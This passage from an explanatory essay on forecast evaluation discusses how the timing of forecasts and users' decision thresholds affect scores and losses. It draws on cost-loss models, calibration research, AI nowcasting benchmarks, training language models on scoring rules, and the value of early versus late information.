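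LiveMacro Score = (*S* − *M*) / (*S* + *M*)

where *M* is the agent's total squared error in predicting these movements, and *S* is the total for the survey, which by construction predicts no movement. A score of 0 matches the economists, and higher is better.

The main results use each agent's last nowcast before the release. Zhao and colleagues also scored the median of the previous calendar day's nowcasts against the survey median at the end of that day. In a separate check, they scored each of the five most recent nowcasts, which went back about six hours, and averaged the scores.

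| Agent | Last nowcast | Average of last five | Median of previous day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.004 | −0.010 | −0.017 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.028 | −0.055 | −0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.029 | −0.101 | −0.132 |
| Qwen3-80B | −0.122 | −0.124 | −0.168 |

Moving the scoring time back by a day put Qwen3-235B ahead of GPT-5. It also dropped Claude Sonnet 4.5 below a simple statistical model that scored about −0.12. Claude's squared error went from 6% higher than the economists' to 30% higher.

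The swap at the top is weak evidence that either model is better early. The 90% interval for Qwen3-235B's score on the previous day ran from −0.033 to +0.009, which includes GPT-5's score. The interval understates the uncertainty because it allows for error in the estimated market reactions but not for luck in which releases were in the test. Two indicators, consumer prices and a survey of manufacturers, carry 61% of the weight, so the ranking depends heavily on about ten releases. Qwen3-235B also scored worse in the final hours than on the day before. Chance could explain this, or the use of a daily median, which smooths out erratic nowcasts.

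Claude's fall is larger, but much of it seems to have happened within hours. If the last nowcast was one of the five in the middle column, the other four must have averaged about −0.119, close to the previous day's score. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the final nowcast contained information that had just arrived. Luck may also have played a part. In July and August 2026, the same model with a plain prompt scored −0.080 on its last nowcasts, which is between its earlier results.

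Either way, the headline figure of −0.029 would be a poor guide for someone who had to act the day before a release. Timing within a single week could also matter a great deal. GPT-5's nowcast of annual US inflation for March 2026 stayed near 2.7% through early April, then jumped to around 3% on 8 April, two days before the official figure of 3.3% was published. Someone deciding on 7 April would have missed the revision.

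On several indicators, the agents improved relative to the economists as the release approached, the opposite of what happened in Prophet Arena. For housing statistics, the economists' error stayed flat in the last days while the agents kept updating, and the agents typically finished ahead. A plausible reason for the difference is that Kalshi's prices can change by the minute, whereas a survey median changes only when economists submit new estimates.

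The early part of this comparison is unfair to the agents, however. Bloomberg usually starts publishing the median of its economist survey in the final week before a release, so Zhao and colleagues used the first published value for earlier dates too. A decision maker three weeks before a release could have used the agents' nowcasts but not this median. The curves also cover only the releases for February and March 2026.

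### How often would an average pick the wrong forecaster?

Himmelstein and colleagues provide the best basis here for an estimate about individual forecasters. They studied 326 people who answered up to 188 questions in 2018. A simple measure of skill averaged each person's accuracy relative to others on the same questions, ignoring when they had forecast. Two more complex measures adjusted for the time left before resolution. Across all the questions, the simple measure correlated at 0.83 with one of these and 0.78 with the other.

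If two measures with correlation *r* follow a joint normal distribution, they rank a share arccos(*r*)/π of all pairs of people in opposite orders. Correlations of 0.83 and 0.78 give 19% and 21%, so ignoring the timing of forecasts would change the order of roughly one pair in five. Part of that change is not due to timing, because the adjusted measures also treat question difficulty differently.

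Picking a forecaster for future questions is harder. Himmelstein and colleagues split the questions into two halves by resolution date. The simple measure from the first half had a correlation of 0.29 with one of the time-adjusted measures in the second half, while that adjusted measure had a correlation of 0.40 between the two halves. By the same formula, someone choosing between two randomly selected forecasters would pick the better one 59% of the time with the simple measure and 63% with the adjusted one. Adjusting for timing helps a little, but most of the mistakes come from having too few forecasts. The average participant answered 14 questions and made about two forecasts on each.

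These rates concern overall skill and can't show how often the best early forecaster differs from the best late one. Both adjusted measures treat a person's advantage on a question as the same at every lead time, so they cannot detect changes in ranking between early and late forecasts. The simple measure also averages only the forecasts people chose to submit, while a tournament score covers every day.

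A time average is unlikely to mislead someone choosing between superforecasters and the general public at lead times of up to 300 days. It could easily mislead someone choosing between an AI model and a live market price, although Prophet Arena's evidence comes mostly from sport. The LiveMacro results are too noisy to estimate how often the ranking of two leading AI models changes between early and late forecasts. They also cover lead times of weeks or months at most, so they don't apply to decisions that depend on forecasts years ahead.

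Determining whether rankings change between early and late forecasts would take far more data than ranking forecasters overall. Suppose one forecaster's early Brier score is truly better than another's by 0.02, and the difference between their scores varies across independent questions with a standard deviation of 0.2. To have an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5% significance level, we would need about 800 questions, each with forecasts from both at the relevant lead time.

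## How does a decision turn a forecasting error into a loss?

A gap of 0.02 in Brier score has no price until somebody acts on the forecasts. The simplest way to put a price on it is the cost-loss model, which Allan Murphy studied in 1969. Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, illustrate it with an event planned for Saturday. Cancelling costs an amount *C* whatever the weather. Going ahead costs nothing in good weather and a larger amount *L* in bad weather. If the probability of bad weather is *p*, going ahead costs *pL* on average, so cancelling is the better choice when

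*p* > *C*/*L*

The ratio *c* = *C*/*L* is the organiser's action threshold. If cancelling costs $2,000 and bad weather on the day would cost $100,000, she should cancel whenever the probability of bad weather is above 0.02.

Only part of what she pays comes from choosing badly. When the weather is bad, even perfect foresight would have cost her *C* for the cancellation, so going ahead loses an avoidable *L* − *C*. When the weather is good, cancelling wastes *C*. With *L* set to 1, her avoidable losses are:

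| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast above *c*, so she protects herself | 0 | *c* |
| Forecast at or below *c*, so she doesn't | 1 − *c* | 0 |

Any choice between two actions reduces to this form, even if protection is imperfect. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) gives an example in which carrying an umbrella means a loss of 1 if it rains and 2 if it doesn't, while going without one means a loss of 4 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The avoidable loss is therefore 3 (4 − 1) for being caught in the rain without an umbrella and 2 (2 − 0) for a false alarm, which is carrying one when it stays dry. The threshold is the avoidable loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the two avoidable losses, or 2/5, and that sum, 5, replaces *L*.

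Levinstein also assumes that neither the action nor the forecast changes the chance of the event. That assumption is safe for rain, but a forecast of war might lead a government to prevent the war.

### Averaging over thresholds

A forecaster who publishes for many users doesn't know their thresholds. Suppose that *L* is the same for all of them and that their thresholds are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the event happens, the users with thresholds of *p* or more were unprotected, and each loses 1 − *c*. The average loss over all users is

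∫ₚ¹ (1 − *c*) d*c* = (1 − *p*)²/2

If the event doesn't happen, the users with thresholds below *p* paid for protection they didn't need, and the average loss is

∫₀ᵖ *c* d*c* = *p*²/2

Both results are half the Brier score. Under these assumptions, a 0.02 difference in Brier score is therefore worth 0.01*L* per decision, or $1,000 if *L* is $100,000.

The same reasoning explains why the Brier score squares the error. If the true probability is *q*, a forecast of *p* leads to the wrong action only for users whose thresholds lie between *p* and *q*. A user with threshold *c* pays *c* for protection and loses *q* on average without it, so the wrong choice costs her the difference between *q* and *c*. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the share of users who choose wrongly is |*p* − *q*| and their average loss is half that, which gives an expected loss of (*p* − *q*)²/2 across all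 users. Halving the error therefore cuts the expected loss to a quarter, because half as many users choose wrongly and each loses half as much on average.

Different weights on the thresholds give different scores, and weighting each threshold *c* by 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)) gives the log score. When the event happens, the factor 1 − *c* cancels and the loss is ∫ₚ¹ (1/*c*) d*c* = −ln *p*; a similar calculation gives −ln(1 − *p*) when it doesn't. This weight rises steeply near 0 and 1, so thresholds between 1% and 2% get about as much total weight as thresholds between 33% and 50%. The Brier score gives the higher range almost 17 times as much weight as the lower one.

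Schervish (1989) proved in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* that a single method covers all proper scoring rules and all simple choices between two actions. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) traces the idea that a score is a weighted mix of cost-loss problems to Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966). In Levinstein's version, the weight on each threshold is the chance of facing a decision with that threshold, multiplied by the decision's stakes. The score is strictly proper if the weight is positive almost everywhere.

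No standard score fits every decision. Levinstein considers the chance that his house will burn down in the next year. The difference between 1% and 0.01% matters a lot to him, because at 1% he would pay a good deal for insurance, but the difference between one in a million and one in ten million wouldn't affect anything he does. The log score still gives about the same weight to every tenfold range of small thresholds, so it rewards precision well below the probabilities that affect his decisions.

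The Brier score gives all decision thresholds equal weight, even when the stakes differ. Suppose two people would each pay $2,000 for protection. One stands to lose $4,000, so their threshold is 0.5, and the other stands to lose $100,000, so theirs is 0.02. Counting their losses in dollars would give the second person 25 times the weight of the first. A low threshold often means that a lot is at stake, and in those cases the Brier score understates the importance of small probabilities, such as those of rare disasters.

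### A decision at 2%

If the true chance of bad weather is 0.03, the organiser with a threshold of 0.02 should cancel, because cancelling costs her $2,000 and going ahead would cost $3,000 on average.

| Forecast | What she does | Average cost | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Goes ahead | $3,000 | 0.0295 |
| 0.03 | Cancels | $2,000 | 0.0291 |
| 0.4 | Cancels | $2,000 | 0.166 |
| 0.8 | Cancels | $2,000 | 0.622 |

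Forecasts of 0.4 and 0.8 are both far too high, but they lead to the same correct action. The forecasts of 0.01 and 0.03 lead to opposite actions, and choosing wrongly costs 0.01*L*, or $1,000. Yet the expected Brier scores for 0.01 and 0.03 differ by only 0.0004, while the gap in expected score between 0.4 and 0.8 is about 1,100 times as large. With log scores, the gap between 0.4 and 0.8 would still be about 80 times as large as the gap between 0.01 and 0.03.

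If all the questions are alike, about 2,300 of them would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.0004 at the 5% significance level. Measuring the organiser's losses directly would take just as many, because both measures favour the forecast of 0.03 exactly when bad weather occurs on more than 2% of occasions, which takes many occasions to establish.

Averaging scores across these questions and others can favor the forecaster whose errors lead to larger losses. Suppose that 99 questions have a true probability of 0.03 and one has a true probability of 0.5. One forecaster gives the true probability for all 99 but says 0.3 on the last question. Her rival says 0.01 on all 99 and gives the true probability for the last. The rival has the better expected total Brier score, because the first forecaster's single error adds 0.04 to hers, while the rival's 99 errors together add 0.0396 to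 his. For users with a threshold of 0.02, the rival's errors add 0.99*L* to the total expected loss, while the first forecaster's error adds nothing.

### Adding dates

A decision maker may also not know in advance when she will have to choose. Let *d*(*t*) be the chance that the decision falls on day *t*, and let *m*(*c*, *t*) be the weight on threshold *c* for a decision made that day. As before, this weight is the likelihood of the threshold times the stakes. If *pₜ* is the forecast on day *t*, then

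decision-weighted score = Σₜ *d*(*t*) ∫₀¹ *m*(*c*, *t*) × loss(*pₜ*, *c*) d*c*

where the loss is the avoidable loss in the first table. If all *T* days are equally likely, then *d*(*t*) = 1/*T*. If all thresholds are also equally likely and the stakes never change, then *m* = 1. The formula becomes the average of (*pₜ* − *y*)²/2 over all the days, which is half the time-averaged Brier score. So the time average is itself a decision-weighted score, and it is the right one for somebody who has no idea when she will have to act or what her threshold will be.

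In the earlier 100-day example, where the event happened, Forecaster A moved from 0.4 to 0.9 after 20 days and had a better time-averaged Brier score than Forecaster B, who stayed at 0.7. If thresholds are equally likely and the decision has a chance *π* of falling in the first 20 days, A's users lose less on average only when

0.36*π* + 0.01(1 − *π*) < 0.09

A leads when *π*, the probability of an early decision, is below about 23%. A time average is equivalent to setting *π* at 20%, so A loses its lead if early decisions are only slightly more likely than that.

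A's lead also depends on the users' thresholds. After day 20, A's forecast of 0.9 and B's of 0.7 lead to different actions only for people with thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9, for whom a false alarm is much worse than a missed event. If everybody's threshold is 0.5, B's users lose nothing on any day. A's users lose 0.5*L* if they decide in the first 20 days, so they lose 0.1*L* on average even when all dates are equally likely.

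Thresholds can also change over time, because protection often becomes more expensive as the event approaches. Jewson and colleagues give the organiser a lower cancellation charge on Thursday than on Friday. If the charges were $2,000 and $5,000, her threshold would be 0.02 on Thursday and 0.05 on Friday, assuming she had to make a final choice on either day. A forecast of 0.03 would then lead her to cancel on Thursday but go ahead on Friday. An early forecast can therefore need to be more precise at low probabilities than a late one, even though less information is available.

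The formula assumes that the forecasts don't determine when the decision happens. That assumption is false for someone who checks the forecast every morning and acts on the first day it passes her threshold, or for someone who can wait for a better forecast.

### Scoring a range of thresholds

If all users have the same known threshold, putting all the weight there gives the elementary score described earlier, which is proper but not strictly proper. An honest forecast leads to the action the forecaster believes is better, but so does any other report on the same side of the threshold, and such reports could be useless to anyone with a different threshold. Keeping a small weight on all the other thresholds makes the score strictly proper.

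Much of machine learning research evaluates classifiers at a single threshold. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers that tested yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy, the share of cases classified correctly. Accuracy treats a missed event and a false alarm as equally bad, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. Fewer than 15% used a proper score such as the Brier or log score.

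Between a single threshold and all of them lies a range. Medical researchers objected in 2017 that the Brier score gives weight to thresholds that no doctor would consider. Flores and colleagues respond by averaging only over plausible thresholds, from *a* to *b*. The first step is to move any forecast outside the range to its nearer end. If *p′* is the adjusted forecast, the average avoidable loss is

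[(1 − *p′*)² − (1 − *b*)²] / (2(*b* − *a*)) if the event happens, and

[*p′*² − *a*²] / (2(*b* − *a*)) if it doesn't

Flores and colleagues leave out the 2 in the denominator, which doubles every score but doesn't change the rankings. Like a score at one threshold, this score is proper but not strictly proper, because all forecasts above *b* get the same score.

They applied the method to models that predict breast cancer. Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen as prevention when a patient's risk is high enough, but they disagree about the threshold. An older standard sets it at 1.66%, and the US Preventive Services Task Force now recommends 3%. The comparison included four models, one of which Flores and colleagues had trained with an adjustment for a threshold of 2%. Over all thresholds, the adjusted model had the worst Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. Between 1.66%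 and 3%, it had the best score, about 18% lower than the others. The result held when they moved the ends of this range moderately. A hospital that chose by the ordinary Brier score would have rejected the best model for this decision, but the adjusted model would be a poor choice for decisions with much higher thresholds.

### When nobody knows who the users are

A good average over thresholds can hide large losses for some users. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) prove this in *U-Calibration* with a forecaster who only says 0 or 1. Half of the events happen, and she is right 80% of the time whether she says 0 or 1. Her Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 she would get by always saying 0.5. The table gives the average avoidable losses in the cost-loss model, as shares of *L*. The last column shows the losses after replacing her forecasts of 0 and 1 with the true frequencies,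 0.2 and 0.8.

| User's threshold | Says 0 or 1 | Always says 0.5 | Corrected to 0.2 or 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average over all thresholds | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.08 |

A user with a threshold of 0.02 loses ten times as much by trusting this forecaster as by ignoring her and always taking precautions. The bottom row, which is half of each Brier score, doesn't show this. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that changing the scoring rule can't solve the problem, because for any bounded proper score, some forecasts score as well as the constant forecast but leave some users substantially worse off.

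Ehm and colleagues recommend plotting average loss against the threshold, which they call a Murphy diagram. If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, the first forecaster does at least as well under every proper scoring rule. In the table, for example, the corrected forecasts do at least as well as the other two at every threshold. If two curves cross, which forecaster is better depends on the user's threshold. Separate diagrams for early and late forecasts could show whether an apparent early advantage exists at the thresholds people use.

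The correction works because it makes the forecasts calibrated. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that no user can do much worse by following well-calibrated forecasts than by relying on the overall frequency of the event. But exact calibration isn't necessary for this protection. They define U-calibration error as the most that any user with bounded stakes would lose in total by following the forecasts instead of the overall frequency. Checking one threshold at a time is enough to estimate this maximum loss to within a factor of two.

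*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) measures how much users lose from miscalibrated forecasts. In its example, a forecaster gives a 0.4 chance of rain on half the days and 0.6 on the rest, but it rains on 20% of the first group and 80% of the second. Both forecasts are off by 0.2, yet someone with a threshold of 0.5 loses nothing, because correcting them wouldn't change her decisions. Someone with a threshold just under 0.4 would carry an umbrella on days when the chance of rain is only 0.2, losing almost 0.2*L* on average on each of those days. Hu and Wu define the calibration decision loss as the most that any decision maker with payoffs between 0 and 1 could gain from correcting the forecasts.

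Nobody can reliably estimate this quantity from a limited record. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with perfectly calibrated forecasts spread between 1/3 and 2/3, no two the same. Since each value occurs only once, an analyst could "correct" every forecast to the 0 or 1 that followed. The measured loss would then be at least 1/9, however long the record, although the true loss is zero. The paper solves this by grouping similar forecasts. The guarantee then covers users who also round the forecasts before acting on them, and analysts can estimate the new measure from a sample with nearly the smallest possible error.

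Rounding is a problem for people with low thresholds. With 1,000 forecasts, an older method that Bairaktari and colleagues describe would round them into about ten groups, and the error in the estimated loss would be roughly 0.1*L*. A user with a threshold of 0.02 can always take precautions and never lose more than 0.02*L*, so an estimate that rough is useless to her. The method would also round a forecast of 0.09 down to 0, leaving her unprotected. A guarantee for decisions about rare events requires a much longer record or a test at the user's own threshold.

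### Training language models on different thresholds

If the weights on thresholds determine which errors cause large losses, a developer could try to build those weights into a model's training. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B separately on each of five scoring rules. They used 7,076 questions about news events, with horizons of 7 to 90 days. The model produced eight forecasts for each question, and training reinforced the ones that scored better than the average of the eight.

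Three of the rules were the log score, the Brier score and the spherical score. The spherical score gives thresholds near 50% almost three times the weight of those near 0% or 100%. The other two rules weight thresholds by a beta distribution. Beta(2,8) puts 86% of its weight on thresholds between 5% and 40%, and Beta(8,8) puts most of its weight near 50%. With the sign reversed, the beta scores are the average avoidable losses of users whose thresholds follow those distributions. The table shows results on 965 new questions, with five forecasts for each. Lower is better in every column.

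| Trained on | Brier score | Loss at lower thresholds, Beta(2,8) | Loss at middling thresholds, Beta(8,8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.0996 | 0.1078 |
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.0993 | 0.1093 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.1003 | 0.1107 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.1017 | 0.1094 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.1093 | 0.1113 |
| No forecasting training | 0.1861 | 0.1067 | 0.1297 |

All five kinds of training improved the Brier score, but concentrating training on certain thresholds didn't produce the best forecasts at those thresholds. The Beta(2,8) model came third on the Beta(2,8) measure, and the Beta(8,8) model came last of the five trained models on the Beta(8,8) measure. At lower thresholds, the Beta(8,8) model was slightly worse than the model without forecasting training.

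The differences among the top four models are too small to rank them with confidence. When Turtel and colleagues scored only one forecast per question, the Beta(2,8) model came first on its own measure and on the Brier and log scores. They also ran the Brier training three times from different random starting points, and the Brier scores ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a wider spread than the gap between first and fourth place in the table. Over three runs each, the log-trained models had a slightly better average Brier score than the Brier-trained ones.

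A plausible reason for the weak Beta(8,8) result is that the rule gave the model little to learn from. When an event doesn't happen, the extra penalty for forecasting 15% instead of 5% is less than a hundredth as large under Beta(8,8) as under the Brier score, because Beta(8,8) puts hardly any weight between those two values. Only about 27% of the events in the training questions happened, so low forecasts would often have been appropriate. Turtel and colleagues also used the same training settings for every rule, and different settings might have suited the beta rules better.

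The experiment provides little evidence about decisions at a threshold of 2%. Beta(2,8) puts only 1.3% of its weight below that level, and the Brier score puts 2% there. The log score puts about 22% there when forecasts can range from 0.1% to 99.9%, as they could in this training. The log-trained model would be the natural one to try first for such a decision, but the published results don't report losses separately for thresholds that low.

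## When is early accuracy worth more than late accuracy?

Forecasts usually improve as an event approaches, but acting on them usually becomes harder or even impossible. The value of early accuracy depends on how quickly each change happens.

The standard measure of what a forecast is worth to someone is its value of information. If *u* is how good the outcome is for the decision maker and *a* is the action she chooses, then

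value of information = E[maxₐ E(*u* | *a*, signal)] − maxₐ E(*u* | *a*)

The first term is what she gets on average if she sees the signal, such as a new forecast, and then picks the best action. The second is what she gets on average if she has to pick without it.

For the event organiser in the cost-loss model, bad weather on the day would cost 100, cancelling costs 20, and the chance of bad weather is 0.15. With no further information she goes ahead, at an average cost of 15. Suppose a new forecast is due before she has to choose. It has a 0.25 chance of putting the probability of bad weather at 0.5, and a 0.75 chance of putting it at 0.033. She will cancel in the first case and go ahead in the second, so her average cost falls to 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 3.3 = 7.5. The new forecast is worth 15 − 7.5 = 7.5 to her.

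*Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) points out that later information is worth nothing if it leaves beliefs unchanged or arrives when nobody is free to act on it. *Valuing predictability* (Millner and Heyen, 2017) retells a story about the first case from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who was a military weather forecaster in the Second World War. His colleagues found that their forecasts for the following month were no better than chance and asked to stop making them. They were told that the Commanding General was "well aware that the forecasts are no good" but needed them for planning.

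Even an informative, timely forecast would be worth nothing to the organiser if it were certain to stay below her action threshold of 0.2.

### Deciding now or waiting

In the model of Jewson and colleagues, the organiser can also cancel a day earlier, at a lower charge. Suppose that cancelling costs 12 today and 20 tomorrow, and that the new forecast arrives tomorrow. She should wait for it if

*p′C*₁ + (1 − *p′*)*qL* < *C*₂

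Here *C*₂ is the cost of cancelling today, two days before the event, *C*₁ is the cost of cancelling tomorrow, and *L* is the loss from bad weather if the event goes ahead. *p′* is the chance, judged today, that tomorrow's forecast will exceed *C*₁/*L*, tomorrow's threshold for cancelling. *q* is the chance of bad weather given that she goes ahead. The left side is the average cost of waiting.

With the forecasts above, *p′* is 0.25 and *q* is 0.033, so waiting costs 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 0.033 × 100 = 7.5 on average. That is less than the 12 it costs to cancel today, so she should wait. If she expected tomorrow's forecast to add nothing new, the probability of bad weather would still be 0.15 tomorrow and she would go ahead. Waiting would then cost 15 on average, so she should cancel today. Today's probability is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to determine whether she should wait.

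The option to wait also shifts the threshold at which today's forecast affects a decision. Suppose a decision-maker's threshold would be 0.12 if she had to make a final choice today. Now suppose she can wait, and tomorrow's forecast will be either 0.5 or 0.033, with today's forecast determining how likely each is. Waiting then has the lower expected loss until today's forecast passes 0.276. She would wait at both 0.13 and 0.25, so scoring today's forecasts at 0.12 would use the wrong threshold.

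The next table compares two ways she could receive the same new information. Without that information, her best choice is to cancel today at a cost of 12. If she had it today, her average cost would be 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 3.3 = 5.5, a saving of 6.5.

| Cost of cancelling tomorrow | Average cost of waiting | Value of the information if it arrives tomorrow | Value if it arrives today |
|---|---|---|---|
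| 12 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| 30 | 10 | 2 | 6.5 |
| 40 | 12.5 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Too late to cancel | 15 | 0 | 6.5 |

If the cancellation charge doesn't rise, she loses nothing by getting the forecast a day later. The more the charge rises, the more of the forecast's value depends on having it today. If the charge rises above 38, tomorrow's forecast is worthless to her even though she could still cancel then, because cancelling today is cheaper than waiting.

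To use the rule, she needs to know how much forecasts typically change between the two days. Jewson and colleagues work this out for well-calibrated forecasts with normally distributed errors, such as temperature forecasts. If the standard deviation of the error is *s*₂ two days ahead and *s*₁ one day ahead, the variance of the change between the forecasts is *s*₂² − *s*₁². With errors of 2 degrees and 1 degree, the variance is 3, and the forecast typically changes by about 1.7 degrees. If accuracy won't improve, the forecast won't change, so there is no point in waiting. Their method simulates many possible versions of tomorrow's forecast. The share that would lead to cancellation is *p′*, and the average chance of bad weather across the rest is *q*.

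Similarly, if later probability forecasts are calibrated and make full use of earlier ones, the expected squared change in the forecast equals the expected improvement in its Brier score. In the example, the expected Brier score improves from 0.128 today to 0.087 tomorrow, so the expected squared change is 0.041. A decision maker can therefore use a forecaster's Brier scores at two lead times to estimate how far her forecasts should move on average, but not how often they will cross a given threshold. Estimating that frequency requires pairs of early and late forecasts on the same questions.

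Jewson and colleagues tested the rule on 2,500 simulated pairs of temperature forecasts, where "bad weather" meant unusual heat. They compared it with three simpler strategies: always waiting until the second day, always making a final choice on the first, and applying the ordinary cost-loss threshold on both days. When cancelling cost 5% of the possible loss on the first day and 10% on the second, the rule had a significantly lower average cost than all three. When second-day cancellation cost 50% or 80% of the loss, applying the ordinary threshold on both days did just as well. The simulated data satisfied the model's assumptions exactly, so the test checks the rule's logic but provides little evidence about how it performs on real forecasts. Real one-day and two-day temperature forecasts are also much closer in accuracy than the simulated ones, which makes the benefit harder to detect.

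### Plans that can change many times

The organiser chooses once, but a firm can change its output every quarter and a government can change a tax every year. In *Prediction*, Millner and Heyen (2021) studied how much accuracy at each lead time is worth to someone who can keep adjusting. They concluded that short-range accuracy can be much more important than long-range accuracy, even when adjustment is costly and the distant future is very uncertain.

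In their model, a decision maker sets a level *X* in each period, such as a firm's output. The best level depends on conditions that she can't know in advance. Her loss in each period is

½(*X* − best level)² + ½*α*(change in *X*)²

where *α* is the cost of changing course. Because the change is squared, moving 10 units at once costs ten times as much as moving 1 unit in each of ten periods. This favours early warnings, which let her start moving sooner. Each period brings a new set of forecasts, one for every future period. Accuracy can differ by lead time, and the model measures it by precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error. As forecasts of the same period accumulate, their precisions add up.

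Millner and Heyen's 2018 version of *Prediction* first considers small improvements and ignores how forecasts at different lead times interact. The value of a little extra precision *m* periods ahead, relative to the same amount one period ahead, is then

*R*ₘ = *β*ᵐ⁻¹ × (1/*φ*)ᵐ⁻¹ × [1 − (*a*²*β*)ᵐ] / [1 − *a*²*β*]

The first factor is discounting. The benefit of forecasting a more distant period comes later, and *β* is the weight on a benefit that comes one period later. The second factor reflects uncertainty. A forecast adds more where less is known, and a lower *φ* means that uncertainty grows faster with distance. The last factor is the benefit of early warning, since information that arrives *m* periods ahead can improve every adjustment she makes before the period it concerns. The term *a* is the weight her best policy gives to her current position. It lies between 0 and 1 and increases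 with *α*.

If adjustment is free, *a* is 0 and the early-warning factor is always 1, so the most valuable lead time is one period when uncertainty is the same at all distances. This lead time gets longer as adjustment becomes more costly, as the decision maker becomes more patient, and as uncertainty grows faster with distance. The shift can be small. With 5% discounting per period and equal uncertainty at all distances, the formula gives a most valuable lead time of two periods for *α* = 1, three for *α* = 3 and four for *α* = 10. A decision maker with *α* = 3 is already quite inflexible, and her choices have only about 8% of the variance of the conditions she is trying to match. But if uncertainty grows fast enough to outweigh discounting (*φ* ≤ *β*), the value keeps rising with lead time.

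The result changes when Millner and Heyen allow for interactions. In their model, the decision maker has a fixed total amount of precision to divide among lead times. Even where the simpler formula favoured the distant future, she would put most of it into forecasts one to four periods ahead, and very little beyond ten periods, however costly it was to change course. They attribute this to good short-range forecasts, which can correct errors in long-range ones as the period gets closer and also help with current conditions.

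This result depends partly on discounting and on the model's starting point. At the start, the decision maker has only her prior beliefs, and better five-period forecasts can't help with the next four periods. If the forecasting system has already been running for a long time, moving some precision from the one-period forecast to the five-period forecast would leave her just as sure about each period when it arrived, because the precisions add up, and would give her more time to prepare. With no discounting, the first factor in the formula is 1, and a longer lead time is never worth less than a shorter one. So the model doesn't show that the same information is worth more when it comes late.

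In practice, high precision is easier to achieve at short range, where it may also matter more. Millner and Heyen's 2017 paper applies the model to forecasts of Atlantic hurricane paths, which improved greatly between 1970 and 2015. Errors, measured in kilometres, fell most at the longest lead times, but for moderately flexible decision makers, much of the gain in value came from smaller reductions at short range. Improvements more than 48 hours ahead contributed significantly only when adjustment costs were large (*α* above 4). Even then, improvements beyond 96 hours accounted for less than 15% of the gain.

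Discounting can't explain this, because the calculation used a discount rate of only 5% a year. A more likely reason is that short-range forecasts were more accurate to begin with, so modest improvements could add a lot of precision. Halving an error from 100 km to 50 km, for example, adds 16 times as much precision as halving one from 400 km to 200 km.

The model also leaves out several features of real decisions. In the model, preparing too much is as bad as preparing too little, which fits rare disasters poorly. Learning about one period also reveals nothing about any other, an assumption Millner and Heyen needed to separate the lead times. The decision maker can't affect the conditions she faces, so they consider the model suitable for a town adapting to climate change but not for the world's efforts to limit it. And some real choices can't be adjusted at all. The American Economic Association's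 *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), an article about the work, gives the example of farmers, who can't change their crops a couple of months after planting. They need a fair forecast for the season even if they have an excellent one for next week.

### Choices that cannot be undone

An irreversible choice calls for accuracy as early as possible if it has to be made early. If it can wait, *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) gives a reason to hold back, because acting now loses the benefit of whatever people learn later.

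The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains the argument using the example of a forest that can be preserved or cleared for farming. As an illustration, suppose farming would earn 60 in each of two periods. The standing forest is worth 20 in the first period and either 160 or 20 in the second, with equal chances, depending on what biologists find there in the meantime.

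| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Clear the forest now | 60 + 60 = 120 |
| Commit now to keeping it for good | 20 + 90 = 110 |
| Keep it now and choose again next period | 20 + (160 + 60)/2 = 130 |

Waiting is better than clearing the forest now by 10, a gain the OECD calls the quasi-option value. Someone who compared only the first two rows would clear the forest instead. If the biologists were going to learn nothing, waiting would be worth only 110, and clearing now would be the right choice.

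Fisher and Hanemann describe the benefit of flexibility as a difference between two values of information. The biologists' findings are worth 20 if the owner keeps the forest, because they raise the expected value from 110 to 130, and nothing if she clears it. Late accuracy is therefore valuable here only if the early choice leaves the forest standing. The early forecast still matters, but the option to wait changes the threshold for clearing now. With that option, clearing now is best only if the chance of a valuable forest is below 0.4, compared with 0.57 if the owner had to make a final choice today.

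Doing nothing can be irreversible too. Fisher and Hanemann consider an authority that must decide whether to control the pollution of a lake. They call a period "critical" if the authority expects that, unless it acts then, acting later will never be worthwhile, whatever it learns. If it lets a critical period pass without controls, further information about the lake has no value for this decision. The prospect of learning more therefore strengthens the case for acting during that period, because the authority can remove the controls later if they prove unnecessary.

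A period is critical if acting after it could no longer be worthwhile, which depends on values as well as biology. The lake's trout might die out without making the period critical, if the authority has other reasons to clean up the lake later. Allowing a steel mill to be built on the shore is irreversible in the relevant sense if converting it into something else, such as a bowling alley, would be possible but never worth the cost.

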